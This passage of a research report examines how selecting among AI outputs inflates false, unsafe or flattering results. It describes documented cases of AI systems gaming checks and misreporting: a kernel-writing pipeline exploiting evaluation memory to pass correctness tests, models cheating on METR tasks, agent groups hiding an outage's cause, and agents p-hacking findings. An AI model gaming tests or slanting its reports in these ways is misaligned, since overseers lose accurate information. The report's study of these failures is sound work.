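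As the number of candidates increased from one to 256, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1 to 13.4 per cent with a reward model called Beaver and fell from 9.1 to 6.8 per cent with a newer one called Skywork. The responses, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were identical in the two tests, so the ranking alone caused the difference. Among the responses the filter admitted, Beaver gave its highest scores to unsafe ones more often than Skywork did.

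A pipeline can return an unsafe response either because no safe one passed the filter or because an unsafe one outscored the safe ones that did. With 256 candidates, the first cause accounted for only 1.6 percentage points of the unsafe response rate under both reward models. Under Beaver, the other 11.7 points, and so most of the failures, came from prompts for which a safe response passed the filter but scored lower than an unsafe one.

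When Wachi and colleagues used ShieldGemma as the filter instead and ranked with Beaver again, the unsafe share rose from 12.1 to 14.8 per cent as the pool grew from 1 to 256 candidates. This increase of 2.7 percentage points is smaller than the 4.3 points with Llama Guard, but the shares exclude prompts for which the filter rejected every response. That happened about 14 per cent of the time with one candidate and only about 1 per cent with 256. When these prompts are included, the number of unsafe responses per 100 prompts rose from roughly 10 to 15, so the larger pool, like retrying, replaced some empty results with errors.

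The real effect was therefore much weaker than the simulated one, and its direction depended on the reward model. The results also rely on a classifier to label what is unsafe, and Wachi and colleagues do not treat its labels as ground truth. They tested at most 256 candidates, so the fall under Skywork does not guarantee safety in larger pools.

This experiment measured unsafe rather than misleading content, so applying it to false beliefs is an inference from the shared mathematics. The theorem requires only that each output either has or lacks some property the filter should exclude, such as making a false claim. For example, the script that checks progress reports for task numbers passes some that wrongly describe the payment module as finished. If these reports are more likely than accurate ones to get the highest scores, selecting from a larger pool will give the manager more of them,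 even though every report selected has passed the script.

Whether false reports get the highest scores depends on the evaluator, and Iyengar's results on wrong answers are again mixed. On MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, the answer with the highest combined score from many evaluators was correct 86 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the pool, compared with about 81 per cent for an answer picked at random from those the judges had accepted. On GPQA, a science benchmark, the top-scored answer was correct only about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 per cent for answers accepted on a single judge's verdict.

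## Chains of selection, feedback and training on selected outputs

Many pipelines split a task into steps and run a *chain* of calls, each building on the output of the one before. A developer can run several chains to the end and choose the best result, or choose the best candidate after every step and continue only from that one. Choosing after every step can distort the result much more with the same number of calls.

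### Selecting at every step

Suppose the company's program now writes its progress report in three steps. One call summarises the test logs, another uses the summary to estimate the remaining work, and a third writes the report. At each step, 10 per cent of outputs have a favourable slant. A slanted summary leaves out some of the failing tests, a slanted estimate assumes that nothing else will go wrong, and a slanted report focuses on what is going best. The evaluator always prefers slanted outputs.

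A single chain is slanted at all three steps with probability 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. If the program runs eight complete chains and keeps the one with the most slanted steps, that chain is slanted at all three steps with probability 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8 per cent. If the program instead makes eight calls at each step and continues from the highest-scoring output, each step is slanted with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent, and all three are slanted with probability 0.57³, or 18.5 per cent.

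| Method | Calls | Average number of slanted steps | All three steps slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 3 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| Best of eight complete chains | 24 | 1.1 | 0.8% |
| Best of eight at each step | 24 | 1.7 | 18.5% |

Eight candidates for a single step usually include a slanted one, but eight complete chains almost never include one with all three slants. As with any single ranking, choosing among eight complete chains can make a property at most eight times as common. Choosing at each step applies that limit three times, so a fully slanted chain could become up to 8³, or 512, times as common. In the example it becomes 185 times as common, reaching 18.5 per cent. To reach the same rate by choosing among complete chains, the program would need about 204 of them, or 612 calls.

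Developers select at every step because the same arithmetic applies to good properties. If 10 per cent of outputs at each step were correct and the evaluator always recognised them, selecting at each step would raise the chance that the whole chain is correct from 0.1 per cent to 18.5 per cent.

Even a weak preference compounds over several steps. An evaluator that only doubled the rate of slant at each step, from 10 to 20 per cent, would produce a fully slanted chain 0.8 per cent of the time. The completely biased evaluator did so equally often when it chose among eight complete chains.

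These figures assume that a slant is equally likely at each step, whatever happened earlier. If a slanted summary always led to a slanted estimate and report, and an accurate summary never did, only the first choice would matter, and both methods would produce a fully slanted chain 57 per cent of the time. The figures also assume that the evaluator has the same preference at every step and for complete chains. In practice, an evaluator that reads the whole chain may notice that the report contradicts the logs, while one that scores only the final step sees just the report.

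The political persuasion experiments described earlier used selection at every step, since each conversation continued from the winning reply. They could not compare this with choosing among complete conversations, because each participant could have only one.

### When later calls see earlier winners

In the three-step example, a later call receives the winning text but not its score. Many pipelines also put scores, comments or earlier winners into the prompt for the next attempt. This often improves the results, but it also changes what the model produces before any selection takes place.

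Suppose the company makes eight calls each week for a one-step report and puts the previous week's winner into the prompt as an example. A call writes a slanted report 10 per cent of the time if it sees an accurate example or none, and 30 per cent of the time if it sees a slanted one. As before, the evaluator always prefers slanted reports. The probability that the winner is slanted is 57 per cent in the first week and 78 per cent in the second, and it eventually settles at about 91 per cent.

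Feedback also makes the rejected candidates more likely to be slanted. Without feedback, 10 per cent of all candidate reports would be slanted every week, but with feedback the share rises to about 28 per cent. If the company then switched off the evaluator and made a single call with the latest winner still in the prompt, the report would still be slanted about 28 per cent of the time. Choosing among eight candidates can still make a slant at most eight times as common as its base rate, but feedback raises the base rate. If a pipeline keeps its highest-scoring output as a permanent example, an error that a fresh call would make once in 10,000 attempts can influence every later call after being selected just once.

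Feedback also makes it harder to rule out intent to mislead in the later calls. A call that imitates a slanted example may copy the slant as part of the style, just as it copies the headings. But a prompt that lists ten earlier reports with their scores also contains evidence of what the evaluator rewards. A capable model could infer that mentioning failing tests lowers the score, and leave them out for that reason. It would then be trying to get a high score, and perhaps to give the manager a false impression. Its report could be word for word the same as one produced by imitation.

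Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested feedback without selection among candidates in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. *Reward hacking* means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The researchers used one language model as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 on a written rubric and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. They repeated this five times, starting from 23 human-written essays. Three human readers then scored each version, and no reader saw more than one version from the same sequence.

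With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose far above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. The judge could see earlier drafts, but when Pan and colleagues showed the same model each essay on its own, its scores stayed close to the human ones. This suggests that much of the inflation came from the judge's exposure to the earlier exchange, not simply from a fixed weakness in the judge.

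The gap between the judge's scores and the human readers' scores was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider when both saw three than when both saw one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, even though one of them had more text to read. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. With GPT-4, the judge still gave higher scores than the human readers, but the human scores rose in the later rounds. Two models are too few to show that stronger models are less prone to the problem, and both are now old.

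In this experiment, a student who saw only the judge's scores would have formed a false belief about the quality of her essay. Pan and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by another team, in which repeated rewriting made tweets more engaging but also more toxic, according to simulated readers.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The AI CUDA Engineer, a pipeline built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, combined selection and feedback. It writes *kernels*, small programs that carry out a calculation on a graphics processor, and is designed to make them faster than the versions in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Lange, Prasad and colleagues described it in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (February 2025).

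The pipeline used *evolutionary search*, in which successful candidates serve as the starting point for new ones. In each round, a group of language models proposed four kernels. Software checked whether each kernel's results matched PyTorch's and measured how fast it ran. The next prompts contained up to five earlier kernels that had passed the check, sorted from slowest to fastest so that the models could infer what made a kernel faster. An archive also supplied successful kernels from related tasks.

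Lange and colleagues reported that the pipeline at least matched PyTorch's speed on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those 186. For some operations, they reported kernels at least 50 times as fast. By 24 February, outside analysts had failed to verify Sakana's claims, and the company had issued a correction and an apology, which *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes. The system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, and it could also exploit loopholes in the tasks.

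The tasks came from KernelBench, a public test set. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to it, describes one trick of this kind. The submitted kernel does nothing, and the evaluation code reads its answer from memory that still holds the correct result of an earlier calculation. Because the kernel does no work, it runs faster than any real solution. If it passes the check, it ranks first, and a pipeline like Sakana's will show it to later calls as the best example so far.

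Sakana's correction does not show how much the feedback contributed. A search that kept the fastest of many independent attempts could have found the same flaw. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 up to 40 attempts at each of 59 kernel tasks. They observed that after one attempt exploited a loophole, later attempts tended to inherit the exploit. They labelled original and inherited cases separately.

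The agents edited files in one workspace per task, so later attempts could build on earlier code. An agent could continue from fast code without intending to cheat, however the first exploit arose. The researchers caught some exploits by calculating the shortest time the hardware could take to do the work and flagging any kernel that ran more than 10 per cent faster than that. They also had a language model review the code, and they left the exploits out of their reported speed-ups.

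Sakana published its revised work in September 2025 as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an updated pipeline on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with loopholes or other design flaws. These figures do not directly correct the February median, because the new pipeline used newer models and the team reported an average, which is sensitive to extreme values. A single speed-up of 124 times among 200 tasks raises the average by about 0.6.

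Lange and colleagues give two examples from the flawed tasks, and in both the kernel's answer fits the task as written. One task was to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix. This only requires multiplying each row by one number, but the PyTorch version used a much less efficient method, so a kernel that took the shortcut ran 51 times as fast. The other task applied softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to one, to a list of only one number. The share is then always one, whatever the earlier calculations produced. A kernel with that constant written into it ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch.

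A reader could have confirmed that both kernels gave the right answers and still drawn the wrong conclusion from their speed. The speed-ups were evidence of badly designed tasks, not of a general ability to write fast code. This resembles the case of the three accurate paragraphs about on-schedule components.

Developers still have good reasons to use feedback. In the September work, models produced more working kernels when told what had gone wrong with a failed kernel than when making independent attempts with the same computing budget.

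Selection can also mislead when no check is broken. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of the guidance for the evolutionary coding agent AlphaEvolve, warns about scores that combine several measures. The search may raise one easy measure and neglect the others. It may also break a rule expressed as a penalty, because doing so gains more points than the penalty deducts. An evaluator that scored progress reports by awarding points for clarity and deducting a few for unsupported claims would have the same weakness. Every part of its score could be accurate while the total favoured clear reports with unsupported claims.

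### Training a model on the winners

Ranking outputs does not change the model. Feeding the winning outputs back to the model affects later calls only until a developer clears them from the prompt and the workspace. But if the developer trains the model on those outputs, the evaluator's preference can also affect single calls whose outputs nobody ranks.

Suppose that a developer ranks N outputs from a model, trains the model to reproduce the distribution of winners exactly, and repeats the process with the same evaluator. The first winner falls below percentile *u* of the original model's scores with probability *u*ᴺ. After *k* rounds, a single output from the trained model falls below that percentile with probability *u* raised to the power Nᵏ, so it is as extreme as the best of Nᵏ outputs from the original model.

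Five rounds of choosing the better of two outputs would thus have the same effect as choosing the best of 32. If 2 per cent of the original reports wrongly describe the payment module as finished, and these always score highest, a single call to the trained model would produce the false claim 48 per cent of the time. Real training copies its examples less exactly, so its effect could be weaker or different.

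El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested one round of such training on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles, with two messages for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 audience members, each of whom chose one of the two messages. El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the message that most of them chose, along with the reasoning the model had written before it.

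They then tested the models on new products, candidates and articles. GPT-4o compared each message with the source material and labelled false or harmful content, and people checked whether the labels were accurate. The table gives the share of messages with false content.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
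| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 6.97% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 7.78% | 6.64% |

In a second version of the experiment, El and Zou also trained the models to predict what the audience had thought of the two messages. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189 per cent, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, but in Llama's posts it fell further, to 5.53 per cent. El and Zou report that harmful behaviour emerged even when they explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful.

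Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. If Qwen wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, the number containing misrepresentation rose from about nine to about 15. False content and popularity also did not always rise together. Misrepresentation increased in the trained Qwen model's pitches, but the simulated customers preferred them to the original model's only 50.08 per cent of the time, which is no real gain. Llama's social media posts became more popular while disinformation in them fell.

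Choosing a winner from each pair cannot fully account for the largest increase either. It can at most double the rate of disinformation in the training examples, from 1.66 to 3.32 per cent if Qwen made errors equally often on the training articles, but the rate after training was 4.79 per cent. The model may have learned a broader habit from the winning posts, such as adding vivid details, or fine-tuning may have made it less factually accurate in general. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen posts would help separate the effects of selection and fine-tuning.

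El and Zou tested whether one of the gains in popularity carried over to people. Human participants chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. At least for sales, then, the simulated audience's preferences partly matched those of real people.

This kind of training selects for behaviour, so it can strengthen any disposition that produces winning messages. A model might come to embellish out of habit, write whatever it predicts the audience will like, or pursue some other aim for which approval is useful. All of these could produce the same winning posts, so a developer could not tell from the scores which one the training had strengthened. El and Zou's method could also affect the model's reasoning, since it trains on the reasoning behind each winner. If that reasoning included a decision to exaggerate, the training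 would make such decisions more likely. A pipeline in which no call initially intended to mislead could end with a model that does, although these results do not show that this happened.

### Groups of agents

Some pipelines give their calls different jobs and let them communicate, somewhat like a company. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared such groups with single agents running the same model on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten required a consultancy proposal and drew on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. The other two required software. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the groups on average scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics.

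In one scenario, a bank asked how to earn more from consumer lending. A single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, because it considered this predatory, and proposed financial health programmes instead. According to a summary of the study by Shen and colleagues, the group proposed to identify customers in low-income areas and offer them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. Its proposal included a compliance plan that would reduce scrutiny from regulators by emphasising wider access to credit. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the group scored 0.8 and 0.35.

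Single agents refused more often than groups, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about 22 per cent of the difference in ethics scores for Opus 4.1. Because a language model had graded the proposals, the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of them without knowing which came from a group. On the same kind of scale, the groups' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' proposals averaged 0.72.

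Shen and colleagues trace the difference to how the groups divided and coordinated their work. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did not consider the ethics of the whole proposal. Some agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but others ignored their emails and left them off later ones. In one software run, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking program for news articles approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation.

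The results depended heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and almost disappeared in a task about treating patients with sepsis, but it stayed at 0.14 in the news recommendation task. The researchers found no general gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. They measured adherence to ethical principles, not false beliefs. The news task is the most relevant to this report because its ethics score depended on how much misinformation the software recommended.

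*Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, Strange Loop Canon's essay about a simulated service company, focuses on a false belief. Five agents ran the company's operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance during an outage at an important customer. Evidence about the outage arrived gradually, and all five agents received the decisive facts in about the fifth round.

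By then the agents had begun to leave the cause out of their messages. The finance agent mentioned "release timing" but not the decision to hold an approval. The engineering agent, working from that message, described the release sequence and left out the decision altogether. The operations agent then recorded the outage as a handoff problem under monitoring. The decisive facts did not change the agents' account. The final record showed the outage clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough that the company owed a credit and a review. A single agent that handled the same scenario kept the record accurate.

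Selection among candidates may explain little of what happened in either study. Important information could get lost even if each agent wrote only one message and no evaluator chose among alternatives. If each handover had an 80 per cent chance of preserving the cause of the outage, three handovers would preserve it only about half the time. Dividing the work adds to the problem, because an agent responsible for one part has less reason to notice what is missing from the whole. The consultancy groups came closer to filtering when they left out colleagues who raised concerns, but the agents were choosing whom to write to, and no component was scoring alternative versions of the same message.

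The outage simulation is also much weaker evidence than the study of 12 tasks. It comes from a single essay that gives no failure rate, and its author had to search for a scenario that produced the effect. The agents stayed cautious when the test looked like an invitation to lie about the cause. They kept the more serious rating when the evidence for it was plain, and recorded the clock correctly in an earlier version of the test. Several scenarios were too easy because the agents shared documents, which let all of them read and edit the same account.

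## Automated research that reports its most favourable runs

An automated research system can run dozens of experiments and write a paper about the one that looks best. This resembles the selective publication of drug trials, except that a single program runs the experiments, chooses among them and writes the paper.

Suppose such a system tests 20 ideas, none of which has any real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result *significant* if chance alone would produce one at least as striking no more than 5 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the paper describes only the test that gave a false positive, the reader sees a sound procedure with a one-in-twenty error rate. A reader who knew about the other 19 could ask for stronger evidence, such as a result that chance would produce only once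 in 400 tests.

Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, derive the same formula for a researcher who tries a new algorithm on many datasets and reports one. They also prove that reporting more datasets does not solve the problem if the researcher still chooses which ones. Suppose a researcher tries an algorithm on 100 datasets, and its advantage over a rival is normally distributed around zero. The average advantage on the best 40 datasets would be almost one standard deviation, about six times the standard error that an ordinary test would assume for 40 datasets. The paper would therefore look far more convincing than one with a single favourable result.

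### The selection step in two AI scientist systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this kind of selection in two openly available systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both use language models to plan a machine-learning study, write and run the code, and draft a paper, and can do so without human help.

Luo and colleagues invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning because the models might have reproduced published solutions from their training on a familiar one. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The AI scientist systems had to develop a method that could learn the rule from labelled examples.

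The examples were split into three sets, as is usual in machine learning. A method learns from the training set, researchers compare versions of it on the validation set, and they use the test set once, for the final measurement. If they use test results to choose among versions, the optimizer's curse inflates the chosen version's result.

In both systems, a component called the reward function selects which finished experiment to take further or report, and it has access to the test results. To find out whether the test results affected its choice, the researchers took five experiments from each of 20 projects. Within each set, the experiments ranked in the same order on test results as on training and validation results. The researchers then made a second version of each set, reversing the order of the test results and leaving the training and validation results unchanged. Each reward function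 chose from each version of each set ten times, giving 200 choices per system and version.

| Training and validation results of the chosen experiment | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Second | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Third | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
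| Fourth | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Reversing the test results gave the best one to the experiment with the worst training and validation results. The AI Scientist v2 then chose that experiment almost half the time, having never chosen it before. The reversal would have made little difference if the reward functions had ignored the test results. The effect was weaker in Agent Laboratory, which chose that experiment 10 per cent of the time, half as often as a random choice would have. Good training and validation results therefore still counted for more there than a good test result.

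Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately misused its measures of success. In a separate experiment, they supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and mislabelled some test examples so that one measure would look worse. A system selecting for favourable results would have reported only the better score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the instructions listed first. When the shape-based measure came first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the worse score. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 55 per cent of its runs and neither in 40 per cent.

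The systems' choice of datasets was also partly arbitrary. When asked to pick four datasets from a list of 20, Agent Laboratory took the first four 82 per cent of the time. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets only when it was given the best previous score on each. With the scores, 47 per cent of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 per cent without them.

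A system can therefore favour flattering results when it selects experiments but not when it selects measures. Selecting experiments inflates the published figure more when the test set is small. Suppose five methods are all 70 per cent accurate, and the luck in their test results is independent. With 10,000 test examples, as in this experiment, the best of the five would appear to be about 70.5 per cent accurate on average, compared with about 75 per cent with 100 examples. The two systems sometimes tested their methods on a subset of the data, or on new data they had generated, without saying so in the paper. In several such runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported test accuracies between 97 and 100 per cent, although the researchers had mislabelled so many test examples that a sound method could be expected to score at most 70 or 80 per cent. Picking the luckiest of several methods could not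 produce errors that large, and they would have misled readers even without any selection.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites this study, among others, for the claim that such systems engage in *p-hacking* "frequently and without human direction". P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The experiment with reversed results shows a preference that no person asked for, but not how often it inflates results in real papers, because validation and test results usually agree, and when they do, both systems mostly chose the experiment that was best on every measure.

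### What an auditor can find in the paper

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four such faults as an automated auditor: poor choice of datasets, training on test data, misuse of measures, and selection by test results. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right half the time. The auditor was right 51 per cent of the time when given only the paper, and 74 per cent when also given the system's logs and code.

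From the paper alone, the auditor detected 32 per cent of the projects that had selected by test results and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of the sound ones. Adding the logs and code raised the detection rate to 67 per cent and the false alarm rate to 27 per cent. A more capable auditor might make better use of the logs, but no auditor can recover discarded experiments from the text of a paper that never mentions them.

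Even with the logs, the auditor would raise many false alarms if the fault were uncommon. If one paper in ten had been selected by test results, only about one in five flagged papers would have the fault. The accuracy figures are also somewhat artificial, because some faults were so rare in the systems' own work that the researchers had to insert them by hand.

### Agents that search one dataset for a finding

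Selective reporting is possible with a single dataset. A researcher can choose which outcome to study, whom to include and which other factors to adjust for, and each combination can give a different answer. Coding agents can try these combinations quickly.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested such agents on simulated data. Each dataset described a trial in which half of 2,000 people were chosen at random to take part in an employment support programme. It recorded nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them. The researchers told the agents to explore the data as they saw fit and give a research team one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study.

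GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 datasets, compared with 88 per cent of datasets for GPT-6.1-Sol and 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. If the tests were independent, testing each of the 18 outcome measurements once would give at least one false positive about 60 per cent of the time. Reaching Luna's rate of 98 per cent would take about 76 independent tests, which suggests that Luna also varied other choices, such as which participants to include.

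Gunsilius and colleagues then ran the agents' finished programs on thousands of new datasets that again contained no real effect. The programs gave false positives 4.1 to 5.9 per cent of the time, close to the 5 per cent that a valid test should give. A statistician who checked one of these programs line by line might find nothing wrong. The reported result was misleading because the agent had picked the analysis after seeing how it came out.

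The researchers confirmed this by running Luna again on random subsets of the same data. Luna chose its original analysis again 10 per cent of the time when that analysis looked at least as favourable in the subset as it had in the full data, but only 0.3 per cent of the time when it looked less favourable. The pattern also appeared outside simulated data, in three datasets from published economics experiments. The researchers shuffled the real treatments or invented a new one so that there was no effect to find, and Luna still reported a significant result 97 per cent of the time.

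This is partly because the agents were asked for a compelling finding. They were also asked to explain their choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding. A reader who sees such a warning knows to be cautious, but not how much to discount the result. The agents tried to correct for the number of analyses, but this did not solve the problem because they had also chosen which analyses to count after looking at the data.

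Agents can select for favourable results even when they try not to. On a dataset about immigration and support for welfare, Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Across the study, agents sometimes selected strongly while claiming not to. Others did not select at all. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently used the same analysis, even though the researchers had asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable.

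It is harder to tell favourable selection from good judgement in a single report. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes an agent that analysed 84 observations of nut-cracking. The agent mentioned several tests that showed no effect, then concluded "Yes" because males appeared to crack nuts at half the rate of females in one model. The paper presents this as p-hacking, but the agent disclosed the contrary results and had a sound technical reason to prefer that model, since a simpler one fitted the data badly. Without repeated runs like those of Gunsilius and colleagues, nobody can tell whether the agent would have preferred the same model if it had shown no effect.

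### When opposing beliefs do and do not change the answer

An agent's instructions can also influence which analysis it reports, even when they don't specify a result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Twenty agents held each belief, and those on opposing sides of a question had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, with access to the results of earlier rounds, and then picked one of the 100 to report.

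Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposing conclusions. On the immigration question, the average gap between the two sides was 72 per cent of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. Shuffling the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes shrank the gap but did not eliminate it.

The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged over the next nine. An agent with anti-immigration views took a negative estimate as evidence, while one with pro-immigration views attributed the same estimate to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Earlier results therefore affected which analyses the agent tried next, which is the kind of feedback described in the previous section. The final choice of which analysis to report widened the gap further. On all four questions, the reported analysis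 was closer to the agent's assigned belief than the average analysis in its last round was.

Reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis and usually passed it. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 reports, and at least two of three human experts passed 31 of the 40 they assessed. The human experts agreed only weakly, so a pass is limited evidence that an analysis was sound. Even a perfect review of the reported analysis would not have covered the other 99 analyses in the set. Each set of 100 took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so one person could easily commission many reports and publish the most convenient one.

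Another study of the same immigration question found much less selective reporting. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each. The agents chose how many analyses to run, and Claude Code averaged 53 and Codex 18. Under neutral instructions, most of their estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, as were most of the human teams' estimates. Giving the agents an anti-immigration outlook changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions.

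An explicit instruction to select supportive results had a large effect on one agent, Claude Code. The share of runs in which it concluded that immigration reduced support for social policy rose from 10 per cent under neutral instructions to 90 per cent, though the estimates themselves hardly changed. Alizadeh and colleagues explain that Claude Code left out the rule for turning its estimates into a conclusion, such as counting the hypothesis as supported only if four of six estimates are negative and significant. About 19 per cent of its estimates under neutral instructions were significantly negative, so without a rule it could often find a supportive one to cite. Because the researchers had asked for this selection, these runs do not show it happening unintentionally.

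The two studies may disagree about the effect of beliefs because their agents had to report different things. Miao and colleagues required each agent to pick one of 100 analyses, so a slight preference could decide which result the reader saw. In the other study, the conclusion could rest on all the estimates, so a preference would have had less effect. The studies also used different models and wording, so this explanation remains untested. Miao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which standard instructions, or a hint about the expected direction, shifted agents' estimates only modestly, while explicit pressure inflated them.

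### Selection by the people who test AI systems

People can select among honest measurements of AI systems in the same way. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate the models on a public leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, report that the site let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

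The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to measure the effect of luck. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 20 points each, and four other models ranked between them. A company that published only the higher rating would have gained four places without improving the model. If the margins are 95 per cent intervals, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points above the model's true rating.

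Meta's 27 versions were presumably not identical, so choosing among them could also have found a better model. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they were rated 1097 and 1059. That gap reflects both luck and real differences in quality, and the margins of error overlap. The researchers did not have the scores of other companies' private versions, so they could not measure how much any company had gained. Their simulations do not provide a clear estimate either, since the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they disclose. Others could easily repeat their test with identical copies.

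As with bond ratings, even if every vote was honest, a reader of the leaderboard could not tell whether a score came from a model's only attempt or was the best of many.

A headline figure can also depend on which runs the evaluators count. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model had cheated.

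Suppose, to simplify, that a model solves 40 of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluators leave those runs out, and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. A time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so if success declines slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in the rate can move the estimate a long way. A reader who saw only METR's largest estimate would think the model's horizon was more than 20 times as long as the smallest estimate. Unlike the innocent votes on Chatbot Arena, the disputed runs involved cheating by the model.

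## Whether the result is deception, and how to tell selection from a model's own aim

A misleading report can come from the selection, from a model that aimed to mislead, or from both, and the reader usually can't tell which. Whether to call it deception depends on the definition, which philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about.

### Four versions of the progress-report program

Suppose four companies each run the progress-report program from the opening section with the same model, and differ only in how they select among its drafts. As before, 2 per cent of the drafts wrongly describe the payment module as finished, and no call aims to mislead anyone.

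The *random pipeline* picks a draft at random. The *clarity pipeline* picks the draft that its evaluator rates clearest, and overclaiming drafts happen to read clearly. The *impression pipeline* shows each draft to a language model playing the manager and picks the one that leaves the simulated manager most confident about the project. The fourth company also runs the impression pipeline, but its operator has compared past reports with the logs and knows that the selected drafts often overclaim.

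If overclaiming drafts always win when there is a score, the false claim again reaches the manager about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent with the random pipeline.

### Deception as intended false belief

The traditional account of deception requires intention. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, describe deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. Their formal definition, taken from earlier work by Ward and others, defines belief and intention by behaviour alone so that it can apply to software.

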